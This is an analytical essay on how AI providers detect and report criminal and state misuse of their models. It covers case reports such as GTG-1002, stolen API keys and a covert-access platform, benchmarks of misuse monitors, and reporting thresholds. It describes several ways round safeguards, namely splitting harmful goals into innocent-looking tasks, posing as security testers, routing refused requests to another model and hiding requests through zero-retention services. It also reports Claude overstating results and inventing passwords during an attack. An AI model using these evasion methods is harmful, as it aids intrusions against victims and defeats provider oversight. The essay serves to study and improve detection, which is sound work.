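Providers can see more of the late stage of a scam than of a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a scam into making cold contact, stirring emotion and taking money. Scammers used ChatGPT throughout, including to translate messages to and from their victims, so OpenAI could see requests for payment and sometimes signs that a victim had paid. But most of its evidence about losses came from what the scammers typed, and it couldn't confirm the amounts. A reporting threshold based on attempts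 to take money would suit these records better than one based on the amount lost.

The same report warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI therefore had evidence of the planning and some of the results, but little of what happened in between.

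Google's findings also emphasize early stages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development during the last quarter of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* adds that many government-backed groups used AI throughout an attack, but especially for reconnaissance and social engineering. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China using AI at every stage, including data theft. These state-backed groups may work differently from the mix of attackers Anthropic banned.

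### Rare use or poor visibility

Anthropic's low counts for late stages could mean that few attackers use a model at those stages, or that Anthropic rarely catches those who do. If a provider had 4,000 malicious accounts in a year and banned 800 of them with enough detail to study, its counts by stage would leave out the other 3,200.

| | Accounts that use lateral movement | Share of them in the study | Other accounts | Share of them in the study | Result |
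|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare use | 200 | 20% | 3,800 | 20% | 40 of 800 |
| Poor visibility | 800 | 5% | 3,200 | 23.75% | 40 of 800 |

In both cases, the provider would find lateral movement in 5% of the accounts it studied, although lateral movement is four times as common in the second case. No one could distinguish the two cases from the 800 accounts alone.

About 80% of the attackers in Anthropic's study misused Claude Code, an agentic coding tool, which is some evidence that they rarely used AI for the late stages of an intrusion. A provider can normally see more of those stages in agentic use, so if most of these attackers had run whole intrusions through Claude Code, the study should contain far more lateral movement. But many of them may have used it only to write programs that they ran elsewhere.

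The selection could also work in the opposite direction and overrepresent late-stage attackers. The study required enough detail to classify each account, and an agent that moves through a network leaves a long, detailed record. Scanning dozens of servers may also be more likely to trigger a classifier than a request for help with code. The high share of Claude Code users might partly reflect the same requirement for detail.

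Attackers who divide their work among accounts also complicate studies that analyse each account separately. In October 2025, OpenAI described a cluster of accounts with Korean-speaking operators in which each account seemed to focus on one task, such as configuring a private network or developing a browser extension. An analyst who looked at only one account would see a narrow project, while the whole cluster covered malware, password theft and phishing.

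Providers discover some operations only because someone else finds them first. OpenAI detected two of the hacking groups in its 2024 report after outside tips. It found accounts connected to an Iranian influence operation after Microsoft published a set of the operation's web domains. Records of banned accounts therefore depend partly on which attackers other companies investigate and whether they share what they find.

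The similarity between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results is only weak evidence that their counts of late stages are accurate. Both companies may lose sight of an attacker who leaves the platform, which could lead both to undercount those stages.

Evidence from victims can provide a partial check. In the data on banned accounts, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining initial access, and exploiting software vulnerabilities made up 32%. In Verizon's separate breach records, phishing's share of initial access had barely changed over the past few years. Heavy use of models for phishing had apparently not made it more successful against the organisations in Verizon's data, though it may have helped fraudsters who target individuals, whom the data don't cover. Exploitation of vulnerabilities became more common in the breach records, but Verizon can't tell from this how much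 of the increase is due to AI.

To measure late-stage use, investigators would need to examine a sample of real intrusions, look for signs of a model at each stage, and then check whether the provider had noticed the account. Google may be well placed to do this. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on evidence from Google's own model, Gemini, and on the work of its Mandiant business, which investigates break-ins for affected organisations.

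## Case reports of what providers saw and when

Besides counts of banned accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on individual operations, which describe what the attackers did, in what order, and sometimes whom the company warned. Anthropic gives each group that misuses its models a number with the prefix GTG, for "generative threat group".

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, which the company considers a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers a Russian-linked espionage group (GTG-20006), a set of criminals who steal data and demand payment (GTG-50014), and a case of research on a dangerous virus. The fifth case is the Chinese influence operation against Japan's prime minister that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026.

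| Operation | Stages the provider saw | What it learned from outside | Time before detection | Whom it told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Reconnaissance to data theft | No outside source mentioned | Not stated | Affected organisations, authorities and industry partners |
| GTG-20006 | Reconnaissance to data theft and keeping access | Public reporting on who was behind it | Not stated, though Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations from February 2026 | Authorities and industry partners, "where appropriate" |
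| GTG-50014 | The search for passwords and keys, through to extortion | No outside source mentioned | Not stated, though the attackers used one stolen API key for about three weeks | Authorities, industry partners and victims |
| Virus research | Planning, and later some written results | No outside source mentioned | A classifier blocked the request, but the age of the platform behind it is unknown | Authorities and the other AI companies affected |
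| Influence operation | Planning, and later progress reports | The posts and how many people saw them | Not stated | Not stated |

None of these accounts gives both the date the misuse began and the date the company noticed it. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long any of the operations went undetected or check whether the company would have met a deadline that starts when it becomes aware of an incident.

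### GTG-1002

The people behind GTG-1002 chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Using Claude Code, they had the model do most of the work against roughly 30 organisations, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic noticed the attacks in mid-September 2025, after they had gone on long enough to trigger detection, and took ten days to establish their extent. It banned accounts as it found them, so some may have stayed active for part of those ten days.

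Anthropic could see most of the kill chain, but Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data, for example by listing passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, and a provider would have to do the same before reporting a break-in. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets, and doesn't explain how it did so. If it had relied on Claude's descriptions, it might have warned organisations about break-ins that never happened.

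Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, it spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take.

These figures immediately drew scepticism. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some critics called the account "made up", and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about how independently the model had worked. Several researchers argued that agents still needed human input for tasks with many steps and automated attacks little better than older hacking tools (*Security researchers question whether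 coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*). A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

Later incidents have greatly weakened the argument about what agents can do. OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without an attacker directing them, and in 2026 Anthropic found criminals and a lone activist using methods like GTG-1002's. But these incidents don't confirm Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90%, which it based on request volumes and activity patterns in its own records. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* closely matches Anthropic's description, so it adds little independent confirmation.

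*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* raises the more practical objection that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let a defender recognise the same attacker. An organisation that Anthropic hadn't contacted therefore couldn't check whether it was also a victim. This matters because Anthropic could see only the attackers' use of Claude, and it suspects they handed their access to other teams after the initial break-ins.

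The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after Anthropic detected it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) then asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Its letter repeats Anthropic's account of the ten-day response and adds no separate evidence. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, later told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing new information about AI threats, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

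### GTG-20006 and the hotel networks

GTG-20006 used AI throughout its operations, including to find targets, send phishing emails, move through networks and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected its malware, the group's agents changed the code until the product no longer recognised it. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

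An investigation by Microsoft supports part of this account. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) described these attacks on 31 July, six weeks before Anthropic published its report. Microsoft had observed them since early May and traced the group's other AI-assisted operations back to February. It attributes the campaign to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic says its own attribution is consistent with public reporting that connects the group to Midnight Blizzard.

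Microsoft and Anthropic had different evidence. Microsoft could analyse the malware and the redirected traffic, but at the end of July it was still investigating how the attackers had got into the hotel networks. It suspected the networks shared equipment or management services. Anthropic later reported that the group had used compromised administrator credentials at the Wi-Fi companies. Neither company says when it learned this, so it's unclear whether Anthropic could have answered Microsoft's question earlier.

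Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. Microsoft did find some evidence of AI use in the malware itself, where consistent, detailed comments suggested that a model might have helped write the code. Microsoft's February date refers to AI use in general, and Anthropic doesn't say when it banned the group. GTG-20006 may have used Claude for several months before the ban, but the published dates don't establish this.

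### GTG-50014 and the stolen API key

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they breached a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

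Anthropic could follow these attacks from the search for exposed passwords to the extortion. The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and published it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. They also said they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic presents this only as their claim.

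During their intrusions, the attackers also stole API keys belonging to Anthropic's customers and used them to run further attacks. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a non-profit they had already breached. Anthropic doesn't say who noticed the misuse or how it ended.

Three weeks is enough time for many break-ins that take only a few hours each. A provider that noticed the stolen key on the first day could have disabled it before most of the later attacks and might have prevented the one on the retail chain. Late discovery also puts evidence at risk, because a provider that keeps logs for 30 days starts to lose the first requests about nine days after a three-week campaign ends.

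One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also infiltrated and extorted. If the claim is true, a provider checking whether the user was a genuine security researcher could have found proof of paid work and wrongly dismissed its suspicions.

Anthropic doesn't name the victims, so outsiders can't easily match its account to breaches that companies have disclosed. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) summarises the case from Anthropic's report without adding evidence from a victim. Martin notes that the report includes indicators of compromise for several campaigns, which the account of GTG-1002 lacked.

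### A blocked request about a virus

In May 2026, an automated classifier blocked a request for help with a research grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Such research can also help scientists develop vaccines. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

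The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content of the scientists' requests. Anthropic seems to have learned how the platform worked mainly because the platform's developers used Claude to write code through accounts outside that service. The developers had built a function that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, so no single company could see all of the scientists' requests.

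Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and shared its findings with the authorities and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through zero-retention services. Claude later helped edit written results from the chikungunya project. Anthropic infers from this that the work had gone beyond a proposal, which it could not have told if the researchers had not come back for help with the write-up.

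Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. This protects people who may have done nothing wrong, but also makes the account very difficult for outsiders to verify. In a separate search covering 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a link to such an institution would not be a good enough reason to file a report.

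### An influence operation with a missing middle

In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused a Chinese user's request to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report. The report covered five of the six topics in the original plan, so OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead.

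OpenAI had to look outside its own service for the campaign's posts. Investigators found a hashtag from the progress report in small numbers of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. Videos on a related YouTube channel had at most four views each. According to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. If so, the platforms detected the publishing stage quickly, and many of the posts were gone before OpenAI could count them.

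The user also said colleagues were experimenting with locally run Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and local use would have left no logs with an AI provider.

Public sources support some of the user's wider claims. The user described a campaign to spread false news of a dissident's death, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such rumours in 2023. But only OpenAI can examine the conversations that connect this user to the posts about Takaichi. The company doesn't say when it banned the account or whether it warned the Japanese government or the social media platforms.

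OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two later clusters of accounts for which the evidence was similarly divided. One cluster used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy. Investigators linked it to a wider group of accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of these X accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company could connect them to the operation only through their public behaviour.

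### Whether the cases met the legal thresholds

The next table applies the rules as they stood in early December 2026, whether or not they bound the provider at the time of the events. It assumes that the provider has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

| Operation | California's SB 53 | The EU's Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | No. People approved the main steps, and no known damage exceeded $1 billion. | Probably, within 5 days of linking the model to a serious break-in |
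| GTG-20006 | No. People chose the targets, and no known damage exceeded $1 billion. | Probably, within 5 days of linking the model to a serious break-in |
| GTG-50014 | Not on the known facts. Agents did some of the work largely alone, but the losses are unknown. | Probably, within 5 days for a serious break-in and 15 days for serious harm to property |
| Virus research | No. There was no known injury or damage. | No. None of the listed harms had occurred. |
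| Influence operation | No. There was no known injury or large loss of property. | Probably not. The model refused to plan the campaign, which had little visible effect. |

GTG-1002 is a hard case for California's condition that the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic calls the attack "largely executed without human intervention", but describes the group's methods under the heading "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". Someone who approves the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft has probably exercised meaningful oversight, even if each decision took only minutes. Anthropic was able to estimate those minutes, which suggests that a provider can sometimes judge how closely an attacker is supervising an agent.

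In the GTG-20006 case, a person chose each target, but scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files without anyone's involvement. If the scheduled copying had caused enormous losses by itself, a developer would have had to decide whether the person's earlier choice of target still counted as oversight.

GTG-50014 comes closest to meeting the oversight condition, because Anthropic lists it among the operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input. In the theft from 200 customers of a software provider, total losses would have passed $1 billion only if the average loss exceeded $5 million. Those losses could reasonably count as a single incident because they came from one breach. In a different breach, the attackers took data from thousands of organisations, so a much smaller average loss would have been enough. However, they used Claude more as an assistant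 in that breach, which makes the oversight condition harder to meet.

Whether the three hacking cases would be reportable under the EU's Code depends mainly on its entry for serious cybersecurity breaches. A provider could dispute that the entry applies if spies had only copied files. The location of the victims might also matter. GTG-20006 clearly had European targets, but Anthropic hasn't named the countries where GTG-1002 succeeded.

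The published dates are too vague to fix a deadline for any of these cases, but GTG-1002 shows roughly how the timing would work. If Anthropic detected the activity on 15 September and linked Claude to a serious break-in on 18 September, its first report to the AI Office would have been due by 23 September, two days before the ten-day investigation ended. The company could have reported the confirmed break-in on time and described the rest of the campaign later.

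On the known facts, SB 53 wouldn't have required a report in any of the five cases. Anthropic still shared information with authorities about the hacking groups and the virus research, although it qualifies some of its statements about this sharing with "where appropriate". In the virus case, it had no evidence of injury and had not found that anyone meant to cause harm. It therefore went beyond the Californian duty, and in the virus case beyond the European one too.

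### Operations that don't appear in case reports

Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Martin notes that the company gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Five detailed cases can show that a provider sometimes sees nearly a whole attack, but not how often this happens.

Published case reports omit operations that nobody detected, which makes some reassuring findings hard to interpret. Anthropic's September report includes only one case of misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that case involved distillation, the use of a model's outputs to train another model. Anthropic says these models have safeguards that greatly limit harmful cyber tasks. The lack of other cases could mean that the safeguards worked or that attackers avoided detection.

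Companies also have reasons to publish some cases and not others. A report on a disrupted spy network can make a company look vigilant, while a report on a fraud that ran for a year could invite lawsuits. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, worries about press coverage that blames Claude without mentioning that Anthropic uncovered the misuse. Martin quotes him as writing, "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop."

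Even detailed case reports leave out facts a regulator would need, such as the financial losses and the dates on which the company warned each victim. They also omit what the authorities did with the information in these five cases. Readers therefore can't tell from them whether an earlier report would have protected the French retail chain or any other victim.

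## Experiments on detecting misuse

Unlike case reports, controlled experiments can measure misses as well as false alarms, because the researchers know in advance which conversations are malicious. Misses matter for any reporting deadline that runs from discovery, because an attacker the provider doesn't notice never triggers the deadline.

Most of these experiments use the same few measures. Recall is the share of malicious cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random malicious case higher than a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

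### A benchmark for misuse monitors

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In one part of the benchmark, a user divides a harmful goal into small requests, typically seven, none of which would achieve the goal alone. The researchers took 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests from an earlier dataset and used the model Gemma 4 to write the agent's replies and its tool results. They also made a harder version of each harmful transcript.

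Most of the monitors are language models that score a transcript's suspiciousness from 1 to 10. The table shows four monitors that also run on Gemma 4, at thresholds where they wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag between the first harmful step and completion of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message: the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
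| The whole conversation: the overall aim | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation: the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotations picked out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation raised the AUC on all nine models that ran both kinds of monitor. But a 10% false-positive rate is far too high for a service with millions of users. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the false-positive limit to 2%, five of the six main combinations of Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because the monitors gave the top score to too many harmless transcripts.

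The last column looks poor mainly because the monitors flagged early. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to finding recipients and sending it at message 25, and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 14 gets no credit for timing. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation of this kind, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. The benchmark penalises early flags because they would interrupt an agent's work, but a provider that wants to warn the target would benefit from them.

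The researchers also copied the harmful transcripts and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48% of these copies on most models, while the monitor that judged the overall aim flagged 82 to 99% on nearly all models. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm, but many would be correct under a reporting rule that covers attempts, since the user still asked for help with a crime.

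Another part of the benchmark covers prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from material the agent reads. The monitor that judged the overall aim did barely better than chance here (an AUC of 0.52), while the one that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985. The harmless transcripts also contained a malicious instruction, but the agent ignored it. A provider that relied on the first monitor could report a user just for receiving a malicious email.

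These results come from artificial conversations in which Gemma wrote all the replies. The researchers didn't test any provider's live safety system, and they caution that good results are not evidence that detection works against an attacker who deliberately tries to avoid it. Even the moment at which harm begins is uncertain, since two AI raters who labelled it in 40 transcripts chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. A reporting deadline that ran from the first harmful act would lead to similar disagreements.

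### Harmful goals spread over many requests

In an earlier test, misuse was much harder to detect from single requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) started with biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse to answer, and used a model to break them into innocent-looking parts. Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety classifier, had to distinguish these parts from parts of similar questions that models readily answer. Its AUC was 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, and rose to 0.76 after training on a fifth of the test's own examples.

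Brown and colleagues then had the monitor assess users instead of single requests. It kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of 10 to 400, and looked for a pattern. This raised the trained classifier's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger model improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The single-message monitor in the Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues did much better than Llama Guard in this test, probably in part because it had access to the agent's actions and because the harmless questions in this test were unusually similar to the harmful ones.

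The user-level results assume that the provider can trace every request to one person, which is often untrue when attackers use several accounts or stolen keys. *Magnet* (2026) compares three detectors on 336 scenarios of misuse spread across sessions. One detector keeps a running list of what a user has obtained, regardless of what the user claims to want. For example, a login page and a program for sending email are both ordinary, but someone could combine them for phishing. A web developer might also need both, so the user's purpose remains uncertain even with the list.

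*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) comes closer to live conditions by including ten harmless conversations for every attack conversation. A monitor that stored information about earlier activity caught 81 to 87% of attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% of campaigns at a similar false-positive rate.

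With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, the monitor with memory caught 85% of campaigns but wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations, or about four for every attack conversation. A standard monitor had to flag 9% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns. By one measure of delay, the attacker could take about 25 harmful steps before the monitor with memory reacted. Even a reporting deadline that starts at the first flag could therefore start after the damage is done.

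### A fraudster's conversation with a model

The fraud test by Mai and colleagues measured how much models help with fraud, not how well a monitor detects misuse. They wrote sequences of 12 requests, two for each of the six stages in their fraud lifecycle, about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. They tested 14 models, for a total of 20,088 evaluations, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 6. While developing the test, they found that asking two questions at each stage produced more detail and fewer refusals than asking one.

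Each sequence had one version that stated the criminal purpose and one that gave an innocent reason. The innocent version scored 0.86 points higher for material a fraudster could use and 1.20 points higher for useful information. Both versions divided the fraud into the same steps, so the difference in scores comes from the stated purpose. A provider that looks only for openly criminal requests would therefore miss the conversations in which its model helps most.

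The model refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of evaluations, which scored 1 or 2 for usable material. Only 5.6% of answers contained something ready to use. A rule that required reporting only for ready-to-use material would therefore exclude most of the answers, even though every conversation was about fraud. It might cover a larger share of conversations, since each had 12 answers.

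Refusals were also an unreliable sign of misuse. In one run, a model refused a request because the progression of the conversation "strongly indicates malicious intent". In another run, the same model answered the same request with technical details. If refusals triggered reports, whether the provider reported a user could depend on chance.

The study used requests fixed in advance, whereas a real fraudster would adapt to the answers. It covered only text and simple attempts to get round safeguards, on models from 2025 or earlier, so its low scores may understate what current models would provide.

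### From test conversations to ordinary ones

A monitor can do well on a benchmark and still flag many ordinary conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) applies several monitors to about 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, after setting each to catch 90% of the attacks in a benchmark. One monitor flagged 11.6% of the conversations when its threshold was set on one version of the benchmark and 20% when it was set on another. Two others flagged none. The researchers had first removed conversations that contained known unsafe keywords, which a live service can't do, so false-positive rates in a live service could be higher.

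Detection also depends heavily on a monitor's training. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a classifier detected nearly all the harmful answers in the dataset it was trained on. An off-the-shelf version of Llama Guard detected fewer than 80% of the harmful answers in conversations from another dataset, in which people had deliberately tried to provoke them. A provider's monitor may therefore perform much worse when attackers adopt a method it wasn't trained on.

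### False alarms when attackers are rare

Benchmarks contain far more attackers than a real service does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of flags that are correct, known as precision:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of cases that are malicious, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It therefore flags 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Only the false-positive rate changes in the next table.

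| False-positive rate | Attackers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | About 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| 1% | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

For about half of its flags to be correct, this monitor could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 100,000. None of the experiments described above shows a monitor that has both a false positive rate this low and high recall. The number of innocent users flagged also grows with use. If the 0.1% false positive rate applied separately to each conversation and every user had ten conversations, the monitor would flag nearly 100,000 innocent users at least once.

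A much larger share of the same monitor's flags would be correct if attacks were more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with the same recall and false-positive rate but one attack in every 1,000 interactions, in which 47.4% of flags are correct. The paper suggests checking only at important decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. For example, a model provider could check only accounts that have asked for intrusion tools.

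But the innocent users in that smaller group look more like attackers. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures this effect for agents that follow an outsider's instructions. With attacks at 2% of cases, one detector's flags were correct 11.7% of the time when all the other cases were plainly harmless, but only 3.9% of the time when they all resembled attacks. With a mixture of the two, 7.6% of flags were correct, or about 12 false alarms for each correct flag. With the same mixture but attacks at 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% were correct. The detector had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but AUC does not account for how rare attacks are.

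If a law required a report for every flag, the hypothetical provider would send the authority about 10,090 reports, of which 90 would concern attackers, and ten attackers would still go unreported. The provider could also reduce the number of reports by making its monitor less sensitive. Fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct, so a flag would be poor grounds for the "reasonable belief" that starts the reporting period in New York and Illinois.

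### What human review changes

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but none of these experiments measures their accuracy, so the next table assumes their error rates. Under the ordinary standard, reviewers confirm 80% of the flagged attackers and wrongly confirm 1% of the flagged innocent users. Under the strict standard, which might require a named victim, they confirm 50% of the flagged attackers and 0.1% of the flagged innocent users.

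| | Attackers reported | Innocent users reported | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Ordinary standard | 72 | About 100 | 42% |
| Strict standard | 45 | About 10 | 82% |

Review makes the reports far more useful, but the strict standard misses more than half of the 100 attackers. The ordinary standard finds 27 more attackers but also produces about 90 more mistaken reports. That trade-off may be worthwhile for biological attacks, but hardly for petty fraud.

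Reviewing 10,090 flags at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, or a month's work for 17 people. Difficult cases take much longer, as when about a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated the Tumbler Ridge account. If the provider had only five reviewers and received this many flags every month, about 7,000 would go unread each month.

If the reporting deadline ran from the flag, the provider would miss it in many of those cases or have to report them unread. If it ran from a reviewer's confirmation, unread flags would have no deadline, so the rule would also need to limit how long a serious flag can wait for review.

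## Testing the thresholds against real incidents, and proposed alternatives

Researchers can also check a threshold by applying it to past incidents and seeing which ones it misses. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) did this in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, using ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. They wanted to know when a country should escalate an incident, meaning involve other governments in its response. Escalation has a higher bar than reporting to one's own government, but it raises many of the same issues, such as how severe the harm must be and whether AI caused it.

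### Eight criteria and ten incidents

The framework is a flowchart with eight checks. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, summarise them in this order:

1. Whether AI was a cause of the incident
2. Whether the incident is in scope, which military use, for example, is not
3. Whether it is one of a few events that call for immediate escalation
4. Whether to assess it alone or together with related events
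5. How severe the harm is, on a scale with five levels
6. Whether stopping the spread requires action in other countries
7. Whether permanent harm in one country has consequences for others
8. Whether a near miss exposed a weakness that other developers or countries may share

The framework can result in escalation, an alert or no action. An alert offers help or information, for instance by telling other developers that a safeguard that failed in one model may also fail in theirs. For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the framework would have led to escalation, at which check, and what evidence was available at different times. They then varied details of the incidents to see when the result would change.

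Five of the ten incidents led to escalation and two to an alert. The framework discarded the other three, including an alleged plot involving the poison ricin. Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon leads to immediate escalation, so either the plot failed one of the first two checks or the model's help fell short of expert level. Discarding the case may be right for an international framework, because police in one country can arrest a suspect without help from abroad. It would be harder to defend in a national reporting rule, because such a case is alarming mainly for what the suspect intends to do, and none of the eight checks concerns intent.

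The test is useful for finding wording that people would struggle to apply, but it doesn't measure how accurate the framework is. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk and some unusual cases, so five out of ten isn't a detection rate. They also judged their own framework and left the threshold values adjustable to let authorities choose how much risk to accept, so another team could have reached different results with the same cases. Because every incident was already public, the test can't show how many false alarms the framework would produce in ordinary use.

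### Why thresholds miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four causes of missed incidents: requiring confirmed harm, assessing events one at a time, using legal terms that nobody can test quickly, and lacking the necessary definitions or data.

A threshold that requires confirmed harm can delay a report of stolen model weights, or of credible help with a biological weapon, until the damage is severe and irreversible, even if the developer knew of the danger immediately.

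Assessing each event separately hides harm that builds up across events. Gomez and colleagues would group events that have a common cause and occur within a set period, even if each one is too small to report. The common cause could be a technical factor, such as a shared model or dataset; a similar behaviour in several models; or a shared context, such as the same adversary. For misuse, a shared adversary is probably the most useful link, but the provider has to recognise the same person behind different accounts. Finding a pattern across providers also requires them to use the same definitions and exchange data.

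Legal terms are hard to apply when staff have to decide quickly. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the EU AI Act's category for breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and suggest that authorities agree on measurable substitutes before an incident occurs. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are already measurable, but the provider can rarely measure them itself. A substitute would therefore have to be something the provider can count, such as the number of organisations an agent has broken into.

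Companies also exploit unclear or incomplete wording. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over, and manufacturers responded by denying that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled its vehicles for exactly those problems. The paper also cites research on state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Under these laws, companies didn't report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. After states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's condition that a model acted without "meaningful" human oversight is similarly open to dispute.

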